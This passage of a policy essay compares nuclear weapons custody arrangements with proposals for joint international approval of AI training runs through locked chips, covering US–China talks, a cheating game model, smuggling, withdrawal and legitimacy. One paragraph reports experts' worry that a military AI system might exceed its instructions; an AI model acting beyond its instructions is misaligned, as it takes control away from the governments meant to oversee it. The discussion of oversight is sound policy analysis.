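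An American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew from several NATO countries in 1964 and 1965, but the governments could not agree on whose consent a launch would need. The United States intended to keep a veto. If every other major participant had one too, none could have launched without the others' consent, so the fleet would have offered little to a European government that doubted America's willingness to fight. If a majority could fire the missiles, the United States might have been drawn into a nuclear war it had voted against. France opposed the project, Britain was unenthusiastic, and the Soviet Union objected to any West German share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for the project at the end of 1964.

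An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Engineers might build chips that reliably count five signatures while governments still disagree about whether three are enough. The Multilateral Force also faced an easier problem, because its members were allies with a common enemy.

### The civilian custodians

The closest precedent for a non-military key is the US Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the American nuclear stockpile from the army at the start of 1947. Congress had put the technology under civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The armed forces asked for the weapons back so that they could use them quickly in a war, but President Truman refused in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

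The design of the early bombs helped the commission because crews inserted the nuclear core separately. The armed forces could hold and practise with the rest of the bomb while the civilians kept the core. A general who wanted to use a bomb without permission would first have had to get the core from another agency.

This arrangement ended gradually over the next two decades because, as with Thor, the separation made the weapons slower to use. In 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine complete cores to the air force. Eisenhower transferred many more from 1953. Later in the decade, engineers began sealing the core inside the weapon, so the two could no longer be held separately. By then the armed forces held most of the stockpile, and in 1967 Johnson ordered the transfer of the remaining finished weapons.

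The commission's custody of nuclear weapons is a weaker precedent for a veto than it first appears, because the law let the president order the weapons delivered to the armed forces and gave the commission no right to refuse. The commission could confirm that the order came from the president, which protected against the armed forces acting alone but not against a reckless president. The scientific agency in the invented case would need the power to refuse the head of a government, which the commission never had.

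Civilians still have a role. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, designs, produces and dismantles the weapons, while the Department of Defense has custody of them for most of their lives. The two departments share responsibility for safety and security. A civilian AI agency could end up in a similar position, with real influence over safety standards but no say in whether a particular run goes ahead.

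### International ownership and inspection

In June 1946, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, the United States proposed a much stronger form of shared control. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented the plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

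The authority would have run dangerous projects itself, so it would not have had to approve national ones one at a time. The plan drew on an American report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which concluded that inspectors could not safely police national programmes that kept making dangerous material. The case for the jointly owned AI laboratories rests on the same reasoning.

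Baruch added that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Without this rule, a permanent member of the Security Council could have broken the agreement and then vetoed its own punishment. The Soviet Union objected that the rule would leave it exposed to a majority that usually sided with the United States. It also wanted states to ban and destroy their bombs before controls began, whereas Baruch wanted the controls first. At the end of 1946 the UN commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect against Soviet opposition.

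The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate founded in 1957, works between rivals because it asks for much less. States keep their own reactors and declare their nuclear material. Inspectors count it, install seals and cameras, and look for signs of undeclared work. They treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb, and aim to detect the loss of that much freshly separated plutonium within about a month.

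The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute lets it approve the design of facilities in its own assistance projects, mainly to ensure that they serve no military purpose and that inspectors can do their work, but the agency does not approve each use. Under the agreements that most states signed after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors examine designs but don't license reactors or decide when they may run. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency can report it to the Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

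Inspection may also get too much credit for the limited spread of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, argues that much of the force of non-proliferation is cultural and comes from decades of diplomacy and restraint. Japan, Australia and Switzerland could build nuclear weapons and have decided not to. States have no comparable tradition of forgoing AI.

Ansari would still consider the IAEA's standard right for AI hardware. He argues that governance chips need to make tampering evident, and that demanding chips nobody can break into would set an impossible standard. But evidence of tampering helps only if the other states still have time to respond. Monthly inspections could catch the hypothetical 90-day run with most of it still to come, but the cluster would need less than two days to pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

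### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Nuclear weapons | AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| How often someone must approve | Almost never, and never yet for Thor | Every week, run or checkpoint, depending on the design |
| Who shares control | One chain of command, or allies | Rival states, in the most ambitious proposals |
| Physical custody | Guards can hold the warhead or its core | The developer usually has the chips, code and data |
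| What a thief gets | One weapon, possibly locked | A model that anyone can copy |
| Normal state | Off | On |

A missile stays where it is unless it receives an order, and on nearly every day of the Cold War both governments wanted that. Thor's crews could therefore accept a demanding procedure without daily losses, whereas an idle AI cluster loses money every day. Over the 50 months that some Thor missiles were in service, Buterin's weekly scheme would have needed about 217 rounds of signatures. The pressure to automate the signatures, or to give the keys to someone who is always available, would be much stronger than the pressure that led to the warheads being put on the missiles.

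The nuclear analogy works better for chips than for models. A stolen chip that needs a licence to run resembles a stolen weapon with a coded lock. In both cases, the thief has a single object that is hard to use, and the owner might recover it. If guards fail to keep an intruder out, the Department of Defense tells them to do whatever is necessary to regain control of the weapon immediately. That instruction makes little sense for model weights, because they can be copied and recovering one copy doesn't recover the others.

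The signatories would also know less about what they were approving. Nuclear engineers can require that the chance of an accidental detonation stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, because they understand how the weapon works. No developer could give a comparable figure for a model it has not trained. Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that with nuclear weapons "you basically knew what you were dealing with", whereas experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will develop.

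Sullivan gives other reasons why arms control is an imperfect model. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can determine what an algorithm can do. The line between a power reactor and a bomb is fairly clear, while the same AI model can advance science and help kill people. Competing private companies lead American AI development, so governments would have to control firms as well as each other. Private development could also make joint approval easier, because governments already license companies for dangerous activities, and a state might accept foreign approval of a company's training run long before it accepted foreign approval of its own army's.

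### What a signing scheme could borrow

Thor's separate routes for orders are worth copying. Each government instructed its own officer, and neither had to trust a message from the other. In the invented case, each of the five bodies should receive the file directly, not through a joint secretariat, then calculate the file's digest itself and use a key held by its own staff.

Thor's designers presumably did not foresee the weakness that the officer exposed by leaning on his elbow. That is a reason to let all the parties try to defeat the lock on AI chips before they rely on it. Rival states would have a stronger motive than the RAF crews to find ways around the lock, and they might keep what they found secret. Joint tests with published results would at least expose the accidental weaknesses.

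The terms should also cover what happens when the original procedure becomes too slow. The British and American governments kept the wording about American custody of Thor's warheads after fitting them to the missiles, although it no longer described much of the actual arrangement. An AI scheme might change in a similar way. It might start sensibly, by letting a machine renew licences overnight so that chips can restart, but a year later the machine might be approving whole training runs. The treaty could prevent this by treating any change in who holds the keys, or in what the holders can approve automatically, as a change to the signing rule that requires the scientific agency's consent. The Atomic Energy Commission could not insist on its own consent when the armed forces took over its weapons.

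## Would states accept such a scheme and stay in it?

By late November 2026, no government appeared to have endorsed joint approval of AI training runs. The scheme would achieve little without the United States and China. The two had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had offered the other a say over what its own developers may train.

### Where governments stand

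The newest federal measure in the United States is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It has no legal force, and none of these steps depends on a foreign government's consent.

The US and China have moved slowly in their talks on AI. They held their first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume the dialogue.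 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that both governments lack the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop agreements and carry them out.

In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. Days later Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures, which make rivals less likely to misread each other, rather than arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement. VOA (2026) reports that the channel was still not operating by mid-November and that senior officials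 mostly contacted each other directly.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Shortly before, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. After the meeting, he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

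Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November.

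Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems. This would be a modest step, but it would help the scheme because regulators who trust the same tests have less to argue about when they review the same file. Joint approval would require far more, since a president who rejects "globalist regulation" would have to let a Chinese official stop an American company's training run.

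### The experts' proposal

In September, American and Chinese experts published proposals that the press described as nuclear-style safeguards for AI. The proposals are about the use of AI in military operations, not the licences and inspectors that the phrase suggests. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* attributes them to Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

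Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also asks for a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", without which the countries could sign the same words but permit different things.

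They are concerned that an AI system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, leaving the other government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The newspaper does not mention joint approval of training, and neither government has officially endorsed the proposals. A hotline would help after an accident whether both governments had allowed the model or neither had known about it.

### Would either side gain by cheating?

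Even if both governments signed an agreement, each might gain by breaking it in secret. Aarne and Petrie examine this in an appendix with a simple model of two players, each a major power or a bloc. A player can keep the agreement or cheat, for example by secretly training a forbidden model. Once the other side detects the cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to build the most capable AI.

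The model gives the agreement, under which the present balance of power continues, a value of 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth W. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides, which happens with probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the side that cheated first wins with probability q. The expected value of cheating is therefore

W × (1 − d) × q

and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1, or in other words if q is below 1/(W(1 − d)).

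In the worked case, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The limit on q, the chance that a state wins by cheating first, is then 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. If q were 60%, the expected value of cheating would be 0.81 times that of the agreement, so the state would do better to keep the agreement. If q were 85%, it would be 1.15 times, and the state would cheat.

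| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Cheating pays if the first cheater's chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

If d is high enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give the cut-off for d as 1/W, which appears to be a slip, because 1 − 1/W follows from their own condition. In the worked case, the cut-off is 33%, not 67%. When W is above 2, using 1/W makes agreements look safer than they are.

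The 10% figure comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the 5% to 10% because the respondents were allowing for some international coordination, and because a race could also cause lesser disasters such as a great-power war. They chose 1.5 for W as a compromise between states that would put it near 1 because they are content with their present position, and states that might put it from 2 to 10 because they value territory and resources in proportion to their size.

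The result depends heavily on that choice. At W = 3 and d = 10%, a state would prefer an even race to the agreement. American officials talk as if W were high and d were low. Frudd quotes Trump saying "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI) and Bessent saying that the United States must stay ahead. Trump also told the leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good". These remarks don't suggest a government near the worked case's values of W = 1.5 and d = 10%, though public remarks are poor evidence of what a government would accept in private.

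### Limits of the model

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a nuclear war or be destroyed by an AI. Valuing defeat above 0 makes racing more attractive. If defeat were worth 0.5 in the worked case, the limit on q would fall from 74% to 61%.

Violations also vary in severity. A state might refuse one inspection, study how to break the locks, or train a forbidden AI system in a hidden data centre. The model treats all cheating alike and assumes that the agreement collapses once someone detects it. In practice, the agreement might survive a small violation if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a while, though finding one secret data centre would make the other members wonder whether there were more.

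The model also overstates how well a high risk of catastrophe deters cheating. A state with a large lead could slow down and make its work safer, which would lower this risk (d) and might make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie think their main conclusions would still hold with these corrections.

Another weakness of the model is that the two governments may disagree about the numbers. If China put d at 30% and the United States put it at 2%, China could find the agreement attractive while the United States thought it a bad deal. The model also treats a state as a single actor, although the companies in it may value winning very differently from their government.

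### When only one side's chips are locked

Aarne and Petrie tentatively conclude that an agreement that only verifies how chips are used would be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. If chips only report their use, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. That keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50%, but the agreement could collapse suddenly and dangerously. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips can pull ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted.

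Joint approval seems to share that weakness and may make it worse. If every run needs both countries' signatures, the honest state cannot lawfully respond to cheating with a large run of its own unless the cheater signs for it. Otherwise, it would have to break its own locks first. An emergency release that either state could trigger would solve this problem, but it would also let either state end the scheme in a day by claiming that the other had cheated.

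The time it takes to discover cheating matters for the same reason. Suppose each month of undetected work raises a cheating state's chance of winning by four percentage points, starting from 50 percent. In the worked case, a state would then gain by cheating if the cheating stayed hidden for more than six months.

A recent smuggling investigation took longer than that. The United States suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked NVIDIA for records in May 2025 and carried out checks with Singapore's police. NVIDIA stopped selling to the company that June, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal inquiry. The suspicion is unproven, and inspectors under a treaty might have stronger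 powers. Still, the case suggests that tracing chips through several countries can take a year or more, even after officials suspect a particular company.

Tests at the factory could catch some cheating earlier. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If a manufacturer secretly weakened the locks on 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 20,000 weakened chips, the number in the invented case, discovery would be almost certain if the tests can recognise a weakened chip. But with 100 chips, which could reach the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft within about a year, the chance of sampling one is only about 10%.

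Operating licences would be especially useful against a government that falsely reported chips as lost, because the signatories could refuse to renew the licence of any missing chip. An honest government would lose little, since it would no longer have the chips.

### Chips from another supplier

A state with its own supply of chips could ignore the signatures. TechRadar reports that NVIDIA's H200 is the best processor Chinese companies can buy under American export licences, but that they have ordered few. Bessent says this is because China is trying to build its own range of chips, and that it is "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, the two countries have some time to negotiate before China can train frontier models entirely on its own chips.

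American policy gives China a reason to hurry. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules, effective immediately, on remote access to advanced chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require additional licences, because the department considers chips there more likely than usual to reach unauthorised users.

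These records of who uses a data centre are much like those that signatories to a training run would need, but here one government collects them to keep a rival behind. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, and the latter threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China also has leverage, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. After several years of export controls, Chinese officials might well see an American proposal for locks on chips as one more attempt to hold them back.

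The United States is also organising its suppliers and partners. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA reports that they will cooperate to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power systems and networks that AI supply chains need. The group could eventually enforce rules like those in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, but neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands, both essential to the chip supply chain, signed the declaration. No reported provision requires approval for training runs. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

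Locks would work in both countries only if each trusted the other's hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the protective enclosures for the other bloc's chips, which would give both a reason to make them hard to open. They don't recommend the same exchange for the processor that checks licences, because a hidden flaw in it might let one bloc switch off the other's chips.

### Who goes first

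In the worked case, an even race is worth 0.68 to each side, much less than the 1 each would get from an agreement. But if one state keeps to the agreement while the other cheats and so has a 70% chance of winning, the honest state can expect only 0.41. If each expects the other to cheat, racing is safer for both, even though both would prefer an agreement they could rely on.

The leading state has less reason to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it in the worked case, slightly more than the agreement. It would prefer the agreement if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. The other state can expect only 0.27 from racing, so it has good reason to offer concessions. Terms worth 1.1 to the leader and 0.9 to the other state would be better for both than racing. But the concessions would have to last, or the leader would have a reason to quit once it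 had received them.

Aarne and Petrie expect leading and lagging states to want different promises. A lagging state would prefer to preserve the balance of power, perhaps by holding a veto over new kinds of training. It might seldom use the veto, but could trade its approval for a slower pace or a share of the technology. A leading state would rather keep its lead and promise not to threaten anyone's security, for example by not developing weapons that could disable another country's nuclear deterrent. A promise not to develop weapons that nobody has thought of yet is very hard to verify. By the time such weapons appeared, a lagging state that had accepted the promise might also be too weak to object.

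Neither state would have to go first if the locks were built into chips but left inactive until both states had installed them in an agreed share of their data centres. Treaties often contain a similar condition. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, so none of them has to accept the full obligations alone. But any of the 44 can delay the treaty by not ratifying it, and it is still not in force after opening for signature in 1996.

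### Leaving the agreement

Treaties usually let members leave. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, which is as long as the whole run in the invented case. If giving notice immediately unlocked a departing state's chips, the state could finish the run before its membership ended.

A state could leave the treaty and still have locked chips. If China lawfully withdrew while its data centres held a million chips that needed American signatures, it would still need American permission to use its own chips unless the treaty provided for unlocking them. A negotiator who noticed this might refuse to sign the treaty. The remaining members could have the same problem if their chips still required the departing state's signature. The treaty would have to settle both questions in advance, perhaps by unlocking chips in stages over several years and by replacing the departing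 state's key.

Aarne and Petrie see some advantage in the fact that leaving would be slow. A state could still leave by making chips without locks, but building a large stock takes time, and others could respond before the stock was ready. They suggest that members might even arrange chip production so that no bloc could make advanced chips by itself. That would make leaving harder, but states would have to give up the independent supply that the United States and China are both spending heavily to secure.

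Recent experience with arms control is discouraging. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal were obstacles to a new agreement. The research centre thinks that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may have better prospects than traditional nuclear treaties, but it doesn't propose joint control of computing.

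Domestic politics adds another risk. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's Iran nuclear deal. The present talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chips installed during Trump's presidency could still be in use after he leaves office.

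### Testing whether the scheme is legitimate

An agreement might suit Washington and Beijing and still treat everyone else unfairly. People disagree about what makes an international body legitimate, but six questions would expose the main problems:

- Has every state whose developers need approval agreed to the treaty?
- Does a published rule decide who becomes a signatory, and could an outsider ever qualify?
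- Does a developer receive written reasons for a refusal?
- Can someone other than the body that refused hear an appeal?
- Must the members review the scheme, including who holds the keys, by a fixed date?
- Can the signatories tell dangerous runs from safe ones?

A test could answer the last question. Organisers could take files from past training runs whose results they already know, including some with deliberate flaws, give them to each signatory, and publish how many each one judged correctly. The measured error rates would replace the invented ones in the earlier examples, although old runs might be a poor guide to new models.

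| | US–China pair | Council of leading AI states | Body open to all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Two states write the terms and others may join | Members consent, outsiders do not | Widest, though some states would stay out |
| Choice of signatories | The founders keep the keys | Depends on who counts as "leading" | Members could elect them |
| Reasons | Possible, but secrecy would limit them | Possible, with similar limits | Possible, but more readers means more leaks |
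| Appeal | Needs a third party that both accept | Members with no stake could hear it | An elected panel could hear it |
| Review | Either state can block changes | Depends on the voting rule | Regular conferences, which may fail to agree |
| Competence | Strongest | Strong in some members | Would have to hire experts |

Any of the three could give reasons, hear appeals and review its rules, so designers who leave these out do so by choice. It is harder to make the scheme both fair and competent, because the two countries with the most expertise have the largest stake in the decision, while many of the states with no project of their own couldn't evaluate a safety case.

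A scheme between two states would be the easiest to negotiate, but to other states it would look like two rivals dividing up a technology. Xiao and colleagues deny that China wants such a "G2", but say no framework can work without both China and the United States. A council would spread the power a little further. It would need an objective test for membership, such as a state's share of the world's AI chips, and would have to add or remove members as those shares changed.

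A body open to all states could not require every member's signature. With 193 members, like the United Nations, it would block 86% of safe runs even if each member had only a 1% chance of wrongly refusing one, assuming their mistakes were independent. The body would instead have to elect a few members to sign, or decide by vote. Its reviews could also stall, as the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference did when it ended without an agreed document.

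### Who gains power

Joint keys could prevent one country from using a lead in AI to dominate the rest. Aarne and Petrie describe a dangerous period in which a state that is still militarily strong but falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its armed forces while it still can. A lasting say over AI development would give it another way to protect itself. They also argue that governments convinced of the danger would impose some form of control anyway, and that a shared system could be more open and protect privacy better than one run by a single state.

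The objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a body that can stop training runs has influence over future medicines, software, weapons and scientific research, whatever its original task. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such a regime would have significant potential for abuse. They would put locks only in specialised AI chips, leave personal devices alone, and have members write limits on the system's use into national laws or even constitutions. Those limits would protect people best in countries where courts can overrule the government.

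Sharing the keys between rivals also removes an escape route. A company that the United States refuses to supply today may be able to buy Chinese chips, even if they are slower. If both countries' chips needed both governments' signatures, the company would have no alternative. That makes joint approval effective against a reckless developer, but also against one that had merely displeased both governments.

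### Those who never agreed

A treaty doesn't normally bind a state that hasn't joined it. The UN Security Council can sometimes impose duties on all states, as it did in 2004 when it ordered them to stop terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But any permanent member could veto a similar resolution on AI. Without one, the pressure on states outside the treaty would come mostly from limits on their supply of chips.

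Malaysia didn't write the American rules of November, but a data centre there must comply with them or risk losing access to American chips. Its trade ministry said the country welcomed investment in data centres but would not let anyone use it to evade export controls. Chips with locks would increase the pressure. Under today's rules, an importing country can keep using the machines it already has. If its machines needed fresh licences to keep running, Washington and Beijing could stop them after Malaysia had paid for them, even if their work was legal there.

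An importing country could reasonably ask for some protection before buying such chips. The seller might guarantee that the chips would always run approved models for hospitals and public services, as with the baseline ruleset, and that other uses could be stopped only for a stated violation. Disputes could go to arbitrators in a third country. These terms would not restore the buyer's full control, but they would limit what the signatories could demand in return for a licence.

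Companies don't sign treaties, so their own governments would bind them through national law, and the lock would stay on the chips if a company moved abroad. If China's regulator refused an American developer, the developer might argue in an American court that its government could not make its business depend on a foreign official. Nobody knows how the court would rule. A right of appeal in the treaty would give the developer a fairer hearing and make the scheme easier for a government to defend at home.

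The scheme would benefit states without frontier AI, because they would share the harm if someone else's training run went badly wrong. But it could also keep them permanently behind. A threshold that affects no company in Nigeria today might stop the first Nigerian company that grows large enough to reach it, and the signatories would include the governments of its established competitors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar division by promising countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and by obliging the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Many of the countries without weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their commitments.

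Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as one approver. A hundred of them would then share one signature and have to agree on when to withhold it, but this would still give them more control than any of them has now. The frontier states could also share their models through locked chips, which would let recipients use a model privately without the owner losing its weights or being able to take the model back. Smaller states might value a commitment enforced by the chips more than another promise to negotiate.
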